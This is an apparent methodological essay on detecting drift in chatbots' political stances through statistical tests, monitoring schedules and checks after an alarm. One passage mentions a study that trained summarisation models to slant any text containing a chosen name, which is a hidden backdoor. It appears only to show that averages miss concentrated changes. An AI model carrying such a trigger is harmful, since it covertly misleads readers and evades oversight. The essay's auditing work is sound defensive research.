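In their first trial, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, to remove their safety training, and saved ten checkpoints of each. The models continued prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, and an automatic classifier scored the toxicity of their output. With the tolerance set to zero, the test detected almost 80% of changes even in the Llama checkpoints closest to the original, using at most 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that had changed more.

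The researchers also compared each original model with itself, testing after every 25 prompts up to a total of 4,000. Their test raised one false alarm in 72 runs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two whole distributions, raised four when they repeated it in the same way. This difference is weak evidence by itself, but theory predicts the same pattern.

The researchers also tested for side effects by training Llama 3 on five unrelated groups of tasks, and its toxicity rose each time. The most toxic version was one trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes. It was more toxic than a version tuned to refuse less, which they included for comparison. At the lowest tolerance, the test detected all five changes in every run, and the detection rate fell as the researchers raised the tolerance toward the true size of each change.

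For translation, the tolerance was the effect of adding a few worked examples to the prompt. These raised Llama 3 8B's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 0.168 to 0.177. The test compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a multilingual model that scored 0.297, and detected the difference in nearly all runs after 100 prompts.

The same procedure flagged no difference between two larger models in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. Llama 3 70B scored 0.079 and the larger Aya 0.123. The tolerance was based on the effect of adding worked examples, which raised Llama's score to 0.121, so it was about as wide as the difference between the models. The test worked as specified, but an auditor of political stances could easily choose a tolerance the same way without noticing the consequences. If she set hers equal to the effect of introducing the asker as a conservative Republican,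 which was very large in Törnberg and Schimmel's study, she would probably never flag a change.

### Choosing a tolerance

A tolerance has to be larger than changes nobody cares about and smaller than changes that matter. An auditor of political stances will find it easier to choose one in percentage points. For example, she might decide that a shift of up to five points in support for immigration isn't worth reporting.

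Richter and colleagues' ε is harder to interpret. Their estimates of the distance between some models kept rising as they gave the network more data, so the same ε can mean something different in a longer test. This problem largely goes away when a score can take only two values. If every answer either supports or opposes immigration, the largest gap any permitted network can find is 2*q* times the change in the share of supporting answers, where *q*, the limit on the network's output, is just under ½. A tolerance of five percentage points therefore corresponds to an ε of nearly 0.05.

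Allowing a tolerance greatly delays detection when the real change barely exceeds it. Richter and colleagues' strictest positive tolerance ε was 0.0038, the distance they measured after changing settings such as the temperature. Dividing by *e*^ε for each prompt in a batch of 100 reduces the betting score by a factor of about 1.46. If each batch in the example above contained 100 prompts, the 1.5-fold growth would shrink to about 1.03-fold, and the wealth would pass 20 at the 118th batch instead of the eighth.

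### A bet on the immigration stance

Richter and colleagues tried their test only on toxicity and translation, and there seems to be no published trial of it on political stances. Extending it to a stance audit is not difficult, though, because the test accepts any score between 0 and 1.

For a two-valued stance, the auditor doesn't need a neural network. In each round she picks a question at random, draws one unused March answer to it, and collects a new June answer. If only the June answer supports immigration, she multiplies her wealth by 1.2. If only the March answer does, she multiplies it by 0.8. Otherwise her wealth stays the same. If the model hasn't changed, gains and losses are equally likely, so the bet is fair. Her wealth tends to grow only if support has risen, so the alarm is designed to detect a rise. To detect a fall as well, she can split her starting wealth equally between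 this bet and the reverse bet.

If support has risen from 50% to 60%, the auditor gains in 30% of rounds and loses in 20%. Her wealth then grows by about 1% per round and takes about 300 rounds on average to reach 20. For an 80% chance of an alarm, she needs about 440 rounds. An ordinary one-sided test with a fixed sample has the same chance with about 300 answers per date. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) notes that betting tests often lose a lot of power when the maximum sample size is fixed. But about half of her audits would raise an alarm within 240 rounds, and she could stop them at that point.

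She can add a tolerance in points. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) does this in a test for deciding about a model update, by multiplying wealth by

1 + λ(*Z* − δ),

where *Z* is the newest estimate of the quantity under test, δ is the tolerance and λ is the size of the bet. For the immigration audit, *Z* would be +1, 0 or −1, the June score minus the March score, and the rule above is the case where λ is 0.2 and δ is zero. With a tolerance of five points and a true shift of ten, the best bet is about half as large, and the average number of rounds rises from about 300 to about 1,200.

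Richter and colleagues send every new prompt to both versions of the model. A developer can do this, but an outsider usually can't, because the March version may no longer be available. Without it, she can use only the March answers she stored, each of them once. If she expects to use a tolerance, she has to collect far more answers in March than the simple audit requires. However many rounds she runs, an alarm applies only to the questions she asked.

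Betting lets the auditor choose her next questions based on the answers so far. If early answers about refugees seem to have changed, she may want to ask more questions on that topic, but doing so would invalidate an ordinary test. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) provides a betting framework for this kind of search, in which the auditor looks for failures and stops when she likes.

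### Changes at an unknown date

The tests so far compare two versions of a model. Monitoring a model all year is slightly different, because it may stay the same until October and then change. By then, a bettor who started in March may have lost most of her wealth.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) combines a permutation test with betting. The system sends a fixed set of prompts to a model every few hours and turns the answers into embeddings. It compares these with a stored baseline by shuffling within each prompt, which gives a p-value. It converts the p-values into evidence that accumulates across checks like a bettor's wealth. After an alarm, the latest answers become the new baseline. In trials with hourly checks, the system detected each change of model, version, serving software or numerical precision at the next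 check. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks, or 14,400 short requests at 800 per check.

Like the embedding test, such a system is not specific to opinions. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about a model hosted by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The month before, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 on the provider DeepInfra raised an alarm, while checks of the version hosted by the model's developer raised none. Reusing one baseline is also risky, because if the stored answers happen to be unusual, every later comparison will look a little like a change.

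Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, start a new bet with every observation, so losses from before the change don't hold back the later bets. Their rule for the total wealth is

*M*ₜ = (1 + *M*ₜ₋₁)(1 + λ*r*ₜ),

where *r*ₜ compares the newest text with a stored baseline. The same baseline can serve throughout, and in their tests as few as 30 texts were enough, although the mathematical guarantee holds only as the baseline grows. The guarantee itself is also different. A threshold of 20 no longer means a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. It means an average of at least 20 observations before one. An auditor who collects 160 answers a month would need a threshold of about 2,000 to expect no more than one false alarm a year.

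Zhou and colleagues' most useful idea for a stance audit is to use a language model to identify what may have changed. After they raised the share of restaurant reviews that mention ambience from 52% to 88%, their monitor learned to check whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere, and it detected the shift sooner than monitors with a fixed measure. At a hospital that had updated its note-writing AI, the same method found that doctors were restructuring the notes or cutting unnecessary material less often. A monitor of immigration answers might similarly detect that the chatbot has begun to mention crime more often, which the stance scores could miss. The researchers warn that a change found this way may only be correlated with the real cause.

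Much cheaper tests can show whether anything has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) followed 189 model services hourly for more than four months by requesting the probabilities of a single token, and found 37 suspected changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims for a similarly low cost without access to probabilities. Neither test measures a stance, but an auditor could use one to decide when to pay for a full round of immigration questions.

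### Which test to use

The table compares the options for one family of questions. The figures in the second and third columns are for a rise from 50% to 60%, an 80% chance of detecting it, and a one-sided test at the 5% level, with answers treated as independent coin tosses.

| | Shuffling embeddings | Shuffling stance scores | Betting on stance scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per date | 75 often enough to recognise a system prompt | About 300 | Up to about 440, often fewer |
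| Direction of the shift | No | Yes | Yes, with a one-sided bet |
| Built-in tolerance | No | No | Yes |
| Repeated looks at growing data | Raise the false-alarm rate | Raise the false-alarm rate | Allowed |
| Main source of false leads | Changes of style | Errors by the judge | Errors by the judge |

For a planned comparison of March with June, shuffling stance scores is the best choice. It uses the data efficiently, shows which way the scores moved, and can treat whole questions as the units. It has no tolerance below which it ignores a shift, so with enough answers it will detect a shift of one point. The auditor then has to judge from the average whether the shift matters. Betting is better when she doesn't know how many answers she will need or wants to act as soon as the evidence is strong.

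Once she has the answers, the embedding test takes almost no extra work and is worth running as a check on the judge. If the embeddings have changed and the stance scores haven't, the chatbot may only be writing differently, or it may have changed in a way the judge can't detect. Reading twenty pairs of answers should usually show which is true.

Whichever test the auditor uses, she should write down the statistic, the threshold, the tolerance and the direction of any one-sided test before she sees the June answers. If she tries shuffling, swapping and betting and reports only the strongest result, she loses the protection against false positives that each test offers on its own.

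## When question-by-question evaluation misses a topic-level shift

The strongest claim against question-by-question evaluation is that it will always miss a small shift across a whole topic, no matter how many answers the evaluator collects. If so, current practice has a serious gap, because OpenAI grades political bias one answer at a time and Anthropic grades it one pair of answers at a time.

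Question-by-question evaluation can miss a topic-level shift in two different ways. An evaluator who tests each question for a change between March and June may have too little data on any one question to detect it, which she can solve by collecting more answers. If she instead checks each answer against a fixed standard, she will miss the shift if the June answers still meet that standard, however many she collects.

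### Too few answers to each question

Suppose the immigration family has 20 questions, the auditor collects 25 answers to each on each date, and support rises from 50% to 60% on every question. The standard error of the change on one question is

√(0.5 × 0.5/25 + 0.6 × 0.4/25) = 0.14,

or 14 points, so the true change of ten points is only 0.71 standard errors.

If she tested each question at the 5% level, she would flag at least one question in an unchanged model 64% of the time. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each question then needs a p-value below 0.0025, which takes an observed change of 3.02 standard errors, or about 42 points. A question whose true change is ten points gets that far about 1.06% of the time. The chance that at least one of the twenty does is

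1 − (1 − 0.0106)²⁰ = 0.19.

Pooling the 500 answers from each date reduces the standard error to 14/√20, or 3.1 points. The same ten-point change is now 3.2 standard errors. To be significant, the measured change only has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, which it does 89% of the time.

The separate tests could detect the rise if she collected more answers. With about 125 answers per question on each date, she would have an 80% chance of flagging at least one question. She would need about 730 per question on each date to have the same chance of detecting the rise on a given question. That makes 29,200 answers in total, which a strong judge could score for less than $50 at the price Li gives.

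Testing twenty related questions separately loses power because each result is reduced to pass or fail before the results are combined. An evaluator can recover the power of the pooled test, without collecting more answers, by averaging the twenty measured changes. Publishing the share of supportive answers to each question, rather than only the twenty passes, lets readers do this themselves.

The 89% figure is based on every question shifting by exactly ten points. If the true shifts vary around ten with a standard deviation of τ, and the auditor wants a conclusion about immigration rather than about these twenty questions, the standard error becomes √[(0.14² + τ²)/20]. The table shows how often each method then raises an alarm, assuming the shifts follow a bell curve.

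| Standard deviation of the true shifts | Test of the average | At least one separate test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 89% | 19% |
| 5 points | 85% | 26% |
| 10 points | 74% | 47% |
| 20 points | 45% | 90% |

In the last row, some questions shift by forty points or more, and the separate tests detect those shifts. A conclusion about the whole topic still depends on the number of questions. Unlimited answers to the same twenty questions would raise the 45% only to about 61%, while adding twenty more questions with 25 answers each would raise it to about 75%.

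### A standard that every answer meets

A set of outputs can have a fault that no single output has. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on how to design benchmarks, distinguishes "instance" harms from "distributional" ones. A slur is an instance harm because it is harmful by itself. A model that makes doctors male far more often than any other gender may be doing distributional harm, which only a count would reveal because a single sentence like "he was a doctor" is not harmful by itself.

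Suppose an evaluator passes any answer that is polite and accurate and gives reasons. Such an answer passes whether it is for or against admitting more refugees. If every answer meets this standard, and the share in favour rises from 50% in March to 60% in June, the pass rate is 100% in both months. Testing more answers would not reveal the shift, because the evaluator doesn't record which side each answer takes.

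The average of 500 passes is the same in both months, so an evaluator can average over the whole topic and still miss the shift. In this case, detecting it depends on what she records about each answer rather than on whether she groups the questions.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, give a real example from outside politics. They asked three successive OpenAI models 900 benchmark questions, 50 times each. For the 300 questions that test instruction-following, they scored the same 15,000 answers per model both strictly and loosely, with loose scoring forgiving differences of format. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring and by 0.04 points under loose scoring. Someone with only the loose scores would have concluded that nothing had changed, and a larger sample would have made them more confident in that conclusion.

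Numerical limits can fail in the same way. Suppose an evaluator flags any question on which support goes above 70%. If true support is 60%, chance pushes a question over the limit about 15% of the time with 25 answers per question, but almost never with 2,500, so collecting more data makes a flag less likely. Xu and Wu's rule for single questions ignores changes of less than 20 points. If every question had moved by ten points, the rule would have classified most of them as "inconclusive" with 50 answers each and as "practically equivalent" with several hundred. Xu and Wu also report the average across questions, which would have shown the shift.

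Making the standard stricter is difficult. In an example of OpenAI's grading reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, an answer that openly agreed with a user's complaint about "endless wars" scored 0.67 for bias, and one that set out several perspectives scored zero. An answer that covers both sides but gives one of them better arguments could fall between these two. Anthropic explains that a check on length alone would miss more persuasive wording on one side, but that each added criterion makes it less likely that any model passes. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to opposite statements of one belief. Like comparing answers to opposed requests, this reveals unequal treatment but not a shift that affects both answers alike.

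OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias doesn't rule out stance drift, because it counts only the answers that fail, and a stance could still drift across the answers that pass.

### One large change, and changes that cancel

An auditor who looks only at the topic average can also miss a large shift on a single question. Suppose support for a route to citizenship jumps from 50% to 100% and the other nineteen questions stay where they were. The normal approximation is unreliable when a share reaches 100%, so this case calls for an exact test. With the Bonferroni correction, that test flags the question whenever 16 or fewer of its 25 March answers were supportive, which happens about 95% of the time. The average over the family rises by only 2.5 points, less than one standard error, and the pooled test detects that rise about 13% of the time.

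Averaging over a wider range of questions dilutes a concentrated change even more. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) compared OpenAI models' replies to the same requests from users with typically male and typically female names. Across random requests, fewer than 0.1% of reply pairs reinforced a harmful gender stereotype. For requests to write a story, the rate for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo was above 2%.

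Someone could also create a concentrated change on purpose. In the early 2020s, Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov trained summarisation models to put a chosen slant on any text that mentioned a particular name and to summarise other texts normally. Such a slant would barely affect an average over many topics. It also wouldn't show up in a family of questions on the right topic if none of them contained the name.

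Opposite shifts can also cancel out in the average. If support rises by 20 points on ten immigration questions and falls by 20 on the other ten, the average is 50% on both dates, and the pooled test detects a shift no more often than it would for an unchanged model. The separate tests flag at least one question about 70% of the time.

When providers update models, it seems to be common for scores to rise on some questions and fall on others, at least in tests with right answers. Xu and Wu compared three pairs of models on three benchmarks and found clear changes in both directions in all nine comparisons. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average score on instruction-following fell by two points, but scores fell by at least 20 points on 13.3% of the questions and rose by at least 20 points on 10.7%. When Xu and Wu shuffled the answers between the two models, changes that large practically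 disappeared, so the original changes were not noise. They chose benchmarks on which the models were often neither always right nor always wrong, which leaves more room for movement in both directions, but contested political questions probably leave as much room.

Cacioli (2026) reports a similar pattern in *Beyond the Mean*. The average score on 2,000 exam questions rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. This was the net result of scores improving on 306 questions and worsening on 254, typically by a very large amount.

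*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) also found shifts that cancelled out. It gave Llama 3.1 8B new evidence about a statement in each of 36 scenarios and asked how probable the statement was. The evidence favoured the statement in half the scenarios and counted against it in the other half. On average, the answers moved toward the evidence by only 0.6 points out of 100, because the probabilities tended to rise when the evidence was favourable but often rose when it was unfavourable too. The near-zero average correctly indicates that Llama barely followed the evidence overall, just as balanced coding correctly indicates no change in stance when a model has only become more agreeable. But it doesn't show that the individual answers stayed the same.

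Guo and Cui therefore also average the size of the changes, ignoring their direction, to measure how models respond to pressure from a user. When they told Gemma 3 12B to resist such pressure, its average movement in the direction of the pressure fell by about nine points, but the average size of its movements rose by nearly seven. Some answers had started to move the other way, so the fall in the first average did not mean the model's answers had become more stable.

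Part of any unsigned average is noise. Llama's probabilities had a typical standard deviation of nearly 12 points across repeats of the same prompt, so two answers to one prompt would differ by about 13 points on average even without pressure.

### Changes of emphasis and omission

A chatbot's answers can change without changing any stance score. Suppose half of its answers favour admitting more refugees in both March and June, but the June answers mention crime much more often and no longer mention that refugees have a legal right to apply for asylum. A judge that labels each answer as support, neutral or oppose gives the same labels on both dates, so no test of those labels will detect the change, whether it analyses the questions together or separately.

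Kröger and Barkett doubt that repeating existing tests of political orientation would detect small changes in framing. They cite psychological research in which such changes altered people's judgements. They don't measure how much a shift in a chatbot's emphasis affects its readers, and the older research is only indirect evidence about that.

A finer scale helps a little. Kaplan scored the same replies twice, once as acceptable or not and once from 1 to 7. After Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on correct medical advice, the share of acceptable answers about self-interest fell by about two percentage points, which was within the noise, while the graded score fell by a clear 0.42. But on Qwen with reasoning switched on, the graded score was no more sensitive than the binary label. The model trained on correct advice already got the top mark on 97% of its replies, which left almost no room to register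 an improvement, and the hidden drift didn't show in the graded score either. In one other comparison, a change showed up in the binary label but not in the graded score.

A more promising approach is to have a language model propose what has changed, as Zhou and colleagues' monitor does. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to a comparison of two versions:

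1. A language model reads about twenty pairs of answers, one of each pair from each version, and writes a sentence describing how they differ.
2. A second step scores other answers according to how well they fit the description. These come from prompts that the first model hasn't seen, so it can't succeed by describing a quirk of the examples.
3. A statistical test checks whether the scores differ between the versions, with a correction for the number of descriptions tried.

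The auditor gets a direction and a size for a change she hadn't thought to look for.

Eloundou and colleagues used a similar method and found differences, such as simpler language for one group of users, that they could detect only in aggregate across several thousand chats. This is good evidence that real differences can be invisible in single answers. But human raters didn't always see the differences that the model reported, so an auditor should read some of the answers herself before believing a description. The twenty-question audit also has far fewer answers (1,000), so it might reveal only the larger changes.

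### Direct comparisons of the two approaches

No published study seems to have run both question-by-question tests and a topic-level test on the same stance answers from two versions of a model. The evidence that topic-level methods detect more therefore comes mostly from arithmetic, with support from experiments that tried only one approach or measured something else.

Kröger and Barkett's pooled test detected nearly all the biased system prompts, including the conspiracy prompts that their questions never mentioned. This result is the one most likely to be mistaken for a comparison of pooled and question-by-question testing, but they report no separate test of each question. Reading the answers to a single question might have been enough to detect the bias. Eloundou and colleagues applied two methods to one collection of chats, but they used one to look for stereotypes and the other to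 look for general differences, and they compared groups of users, not versions of a model.

Bhatia and colleagues' design shows how testing each question separately could miss a shift that is obvious across the whole topic. They collected five answers to each of fifty immigration questions. Suppose the judge had given only labels, and all five answers to a question had changed from opposition to support. An exact test would give a p-value of 0.008. With fifty questions, the Bonferroni-corrected threshold would be 0.001, so no question could have been flagged, however much the model's answers changed. Yet the average probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38 after WildChat training.

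The studies that analyse both levels on the same data concern accuracy, and most of their findings go against the claim. Xu and Wu, and Cacioli, found large changes on single questions behind small changes in the average. They also show that detecting these changes depends heavily on repeating each question. Xu and Wu's nine comparisons contain 457 clear changes, by the counts in their results. Their test would have found none of these with only one answer per model to each question, because a single pair of answers can never reach significance.

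Cacioli compared repeated answers with single answers at temperature zero for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The single answers missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions whose answers had reliably changed, and a quarter of the questions they flagged had no reliable change. The paper's counts of changed questions for this pair are inconsistent, so the 42% is only a rough figure.

Question-by-question evaluation misses some topic-level shifts, but not all. It misses a small, widespread shift when there are few answers per question, though an evaluator who records stances can correct this. If the evaluator records only whether each answer meets a standard, and both versions of the system meet it, the records can't reveal the shift. Question-by-question evaluation is the better method for detecting large changes on a few questions, and it is better than an average at detecting changes in opposite directions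 that cancel out.

A researcher with stored answers from several versions of a model could easily get better evidence by running both kinds of test on them, topic by topic, and counting how often only one flags a change. The results would also show which patterns of change real updates produce, which matters more than the power calculations. If updates usually change the answers to a few questions a lot, it will seldom matter that separate tests are weak at detecting small shifts across many questions.

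### Combining tests to cover each pattern

An auditor who doesn't know which pattern to expect can also run a sum-of-squares test. She divides each question's change by its standard error, squares the results and adds them up. Squaring removes the signs, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel. With twenty questions, an unchanged model gives a total of about 20 on average, and a total above 31.4 is significant at the 5% level.

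Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, worked out when this test is a good choice for a large number *p* of possible effects that may go in either direction. If at least about √*p* of the effects are real, the sum of squares is essentially the best test. If no more than about the fourth root of *p* are real, it is better to look only at the largest observed effect, as separate tests with a Bonferroni correction do. For *p* = 20, these thresholds would be roughly five questions and two questions, but the theory is for very large families, so it is only a loose guide here.

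Between the boundaries, they recommend the "higher criticism", which tests whether too many questions have moved by more than some threshold. For example, about 0.9 of twenty questions should move more than two standard errors by chance alone. If five do, the excess is 4.1 questions, or about 4.4 standard deviations. The test repeats this calculation for every threshold and takes the largest result. With twenty questions, the simpler tests are probably enough.

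The table shows the chance that each test gives a significant result at the 5% level, with 25 answers to each of the twenty questions on each date.

| What changes | Average | Separate tests | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question rises by 10 points | 89% | 19% | 41% |
| One question rises by 50 points | 13% | 95% | about 70% |
| Ten rise by 20 points, ten fall by 20 | 5% | about 70% | 99% |

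She can run all three tests and keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% by dividing the 5% equally among them. The best test for each row then has a power of about 79%, 89% and 98%. Dividing the 5% loses a little power, but the three tests together cover patterns that the average alone would usually miss.

Her next step also depends on which alarms are raised. If the average has moved, she checks how many questions moved with it before calling the shift coordinated. If only the test for a single question raises an alarm, she reports a change on that question and looks for a cause specific to it. If the sum of squares is high but the average hasn't moved, she compares the areas within the family. If none of the three raises an alarm but the embeddings of the answers have changed, she can have a language model propose differences of emphasis, then test them on answers it wasn't given.

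## Running the audit over time and investigating an alarm

On 11 July 2025, xAI gave its chatbot Grok new instructions that changed many of its political answers. Four days later, xAI brought back an older set. An auditor who tested Grok in June and again in September could have missed the July version.

### The case for continuing outside monitoring

Political scientists and journalists usually can't find out what a chatbot told people last month, because chatbots change often and answer different people differently, and nobody outside the company keeps a record. Metaxa and Engler (2026) make this the centre of their case for outside monitoring in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment. They want independent groups to question the main models daily or weekly on a wide range of topics and store the answers. They cite a March 2026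 poll in which 46% of Americans said they got news from AI at least occasionally. Even someone who doubts that chatbots sway many voters can accept the argument, because researchers who want to settle that question in 2028 will need answers collected in 2026.

Metaxa and Engler concede that covering many topics, models, countries and languages is expensive. Penn Mediated's *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on the same subject, suggests that institutions should share the cost and make the data public. It adds that the questions have to resemble what people really ask, which requires studying real use first.

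Metaxa has already helped build a monitor of this kind, though it tracks refusals rather than stances. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, which prompts models every two weeks to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social topics and counts how many they refuse. The researchers froze each page at one revision so that later edits to Wikipedia can't affect the results. They estimate that weekly runs on DeepSeek and two OpenAI models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year with one attempt per page, and up to a hundred times more with repeated attempts.

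A stance audit is cheaper because its questions are one line long instead of an encyclopedia page. Suppose the immigration auditor expands to twelve watched topics and four control topics, with forty questions on each topic and twenty answers to each question. That makes 12,800 answers a round. At the price Li gives for a strong judge, scoring a round costs about $20, so weekly rounds cost roughly $1,100 a year. Generating the answers costs extra.

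### A schedule

New releases are the obvious times to test, but testing only then would miss some changes. *Changing Tunes* (Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers drifted slightly to the right, more on some topics than others, and the shifts often coincided with new releases. Vasilyev cites a 2025 study in which Cen and colleagues queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season and found some abrupt changes that matched no known update.

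Some changes last only days. Vasilyev questioned Claude Opus 5 every day for a month, and it became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The share of presidential actions that it scored as having no lasting effect rose from 0.3% to 8% at one effort setting and from 2.5% to 14% at the other. The scores returned to normal on the day of the release. Anthropic's published system prompt hadn't changed, and Vasilyev couldn't find the cause. An auditor who had collected a whole round on one of those days would have reported a drift that was gone a week later.

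She should therefore spread each round over at least a week and compare the days with one another.

| When | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Before monitoring starts | Collects two full rounds a week apart and stores both as the baseline |
| Every week | Asks five questions per topic, plus the model's knowledge cutoff |
| Every month | Collects a full round, spread over seven days |
| After a release or a published prompt change | Collects an extra full round |
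| Every year | Replaces up to a quarter of the questions, with an overlap |

Asking about the knowledge cutoff adds almost nothing to the cost of an audit. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 told Vasilyev its cutoff was August 2026 instead of January, and on those days its comments were 16% longer and it rated proposed reforms as less contested. Even if the stated date was wrong, the change was a sign that Anthropic was serving something different under the same name.

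Two baseline rounds show how much an unchanged model varies over a week. Each monthly round needs to be compared with this baseline as well as with the previous month, because a stance that moves 1.5 points a month will look stable from one month to the next but will have moved 18 points by the end of the year.

Some questions will go out of date, for example because parliament passes the law they ask about. A replacement has no baseline, so the auditor asks both the old and new questions for one round before dropping the old ones. Suppose that in September the old set averages 52% support and the new set 58%, and in December the new set averages 63%. Support has risen by five points since September, not by the eleven points found by comparing the new set in December with the old set in September. Each replacement adds some error to the comparison over time, which is a reason to keep most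 of the questions unchanged for years.

### Testing many topics

With twelve topics and a 5% threshold for each, an unchanged model raises at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% of rounds, if the tests are independent. Over a year of monthly rounds, the auditor would expect about seven false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction, which she used earlier for separate questions, also works for topics. It lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or 0.0042. Suppose the four smallest p-values in a round are 0.001 for immigration, 0.004 for policing, 0.012 for taxes and 0.03 for abortion, and the rest are above 0.1. Only the p-values for immigration and policing are below the threshold.

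A more lenient method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the topics it flags rather than the chance of any false alarm. The auditor ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* at which the p-value is no greater than 0.05*k*/*m*, and flags that topic and all those ranked before it. This adds taxes, whose p-value is within the third threshold of 0.0125, but not abortion, whose p-value exceeds the fourth threshold of 0.0167. The procedure is a good way to choose which topics to investigate, but the auditor should use the stricter threshold before publishing an accusation.

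Neither calculation accounts for the other eleven rounds in the year. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole year at 5%, she has to divide 0.05 by 144, the total number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.00035. A test that swaps whole questions needs at least 13 questions in the family to produce a p-value that small, and a test that shuffles answers needs about 3,000 shuffles. With the betting test, she can already look as often as she likes, so she divides only by the number of topics, which raises the wealth needed for an alarm on each topic from 20 to 240.

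When a monitor tracks hundreds of topics, readers notice the ones that moved and easily forget how many others were tracked. In late August 2025, AI Watchman showed GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic "Israel Global Image" rising from 20% to 60%. Each topic has at most about ten pages, so the rise amounts to about four extra refusals at most, on one of 421 topics. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure. That's possible, but one jump of this size among so many topics is weak evidence unless it appears again when the test is repeated.

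### Fixing the alarm rule in advance

An alarm rule for the immigration audit could read: "Raise an alarm if the corrected p-value for a topic is below 0.05, the average shift is at least five points, and a second round within two weeks shows a shift in the same direction." The auditor dates and publishes the rule before the first comparison. The five-point minimum is her tolerance, and the second round screens out short episodes like the one with Opus 5. A short episode may still deserve reporting in the week before an election, so she should also decide beforehand what to do about a shift that the second round doesn't confirm.

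The dates to compare should also be chosen before looking at the data. Vasilyev noticed the five odd days by looking at the data, so testing those days against the others would have been circular. He instead compared all the days before the release with all the days from the release onwards. That split grouped four ordinary days with the odd ones, which diluted the difference, but 11 of the 12 measures still differed significantly. An auditor can likewise split the data at the dates of releases, published prompt changes and elections.

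### What to check after an alarm

Suppose support for immigration has risen by 12 points and triggered the alarm. The auditor should first run the checks that are easy and most likely to show that the alarm is false.

1. She rescores the old and new answers together, in random order, with one frozen judge.
2. She repeats the comparison on questions she has held back.
3. She subtracts the movement on the control topics.
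4. She reads the answers that moved most.
5. She finds out whether the facts or the news changed.

Rescoring comes first because scoring rules can go out of date without anyone noticing. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1, Dai and colleagues had to write an almost completely new list of phrases that identify refusals. With the old list, they would have missed many of GPT-5's refusals and overstated the fall in the refusal rate.

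The auditor has asked the **held-back questions** in every round but left the answers unscored until now. They give a better estimate of the shift than the scored questions, because chance probably contributed to the alarm, as it probably did to Kaplan's first result on self-interest. If support has risen by 12 points on the scored questions and by 9 on the held-back ones, the auditor should report 9.

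She should also repeat some of the questions many more times. Dai and colleagues did this after GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion pages rose from zero to 20% in the first week of September 2025 and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards. They asked GPT-4.1 to repeat the page "Abortion" another 100 times. It refused outright 88 times and avoided the request the other 12. It never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out of 100, although the monitor had never flagged that page.

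The researchers conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase. The reruns are strong evidence about how GPT-4.1 behaved in September, but weaker evidence about August, when the monitor made only one attempt per page in each round. The result for "Anti-abortion movements" shows how much a single attempt can miss.

**Control topics.** If support has risen by 0.12 on immigration and by 0.04 on the control topics, the shift specific to immigration is

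(*v*_topic,June − *v*_topic,March) − (*v*_control,June − *v*_control,March) = 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08.

A shared rise of 0.04 could easily come from a model becoming more willing to take sides. Such a model would support more proposals on every topic and also oppose more.

Subtracting the control figure adds uncertainty, because that figure is also an estimate. If the topic and a single control each have a standard error of 0.03, the standard error of the difference is √(0.03² + 0.03²) = 0.042, and the 95% interval around a difference of 0.08 just includes zero. Averaging four controls of the same size reduces the standard error of the control figure to 0.015, and the interval then runs from about 0.01 to 0.15.

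That interval assumes the controls all moved by similar amounts. If three of the four rose by 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02 and the fourth fell by 0.02, their average is still 0.04, but the 0.12 change on immigration no longer stands out much from ordinary topic movement.

The choice of controls determines what the subtraction removes. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used pineapple on pizza as a control in 7,500 conversations with six chatbots. All six agreed with the user about pizza, but they behaved quite differently from one another on abortion, where Google's Gemma refused every user. A provider can evidently set a separate policy for politics. A change in that policy could shift answers on immigration, abortion and wolf hunting together without affecting answers on pizza, so an audit needs a trivial control as well as several political ones. If the political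 controls moved and the trivial one didn't, the 0.04 may be part of a political change, and subtracting it would hide that part. Reporting both the total of 0.12 and the 0.08 beyond the controls avoids this problem.

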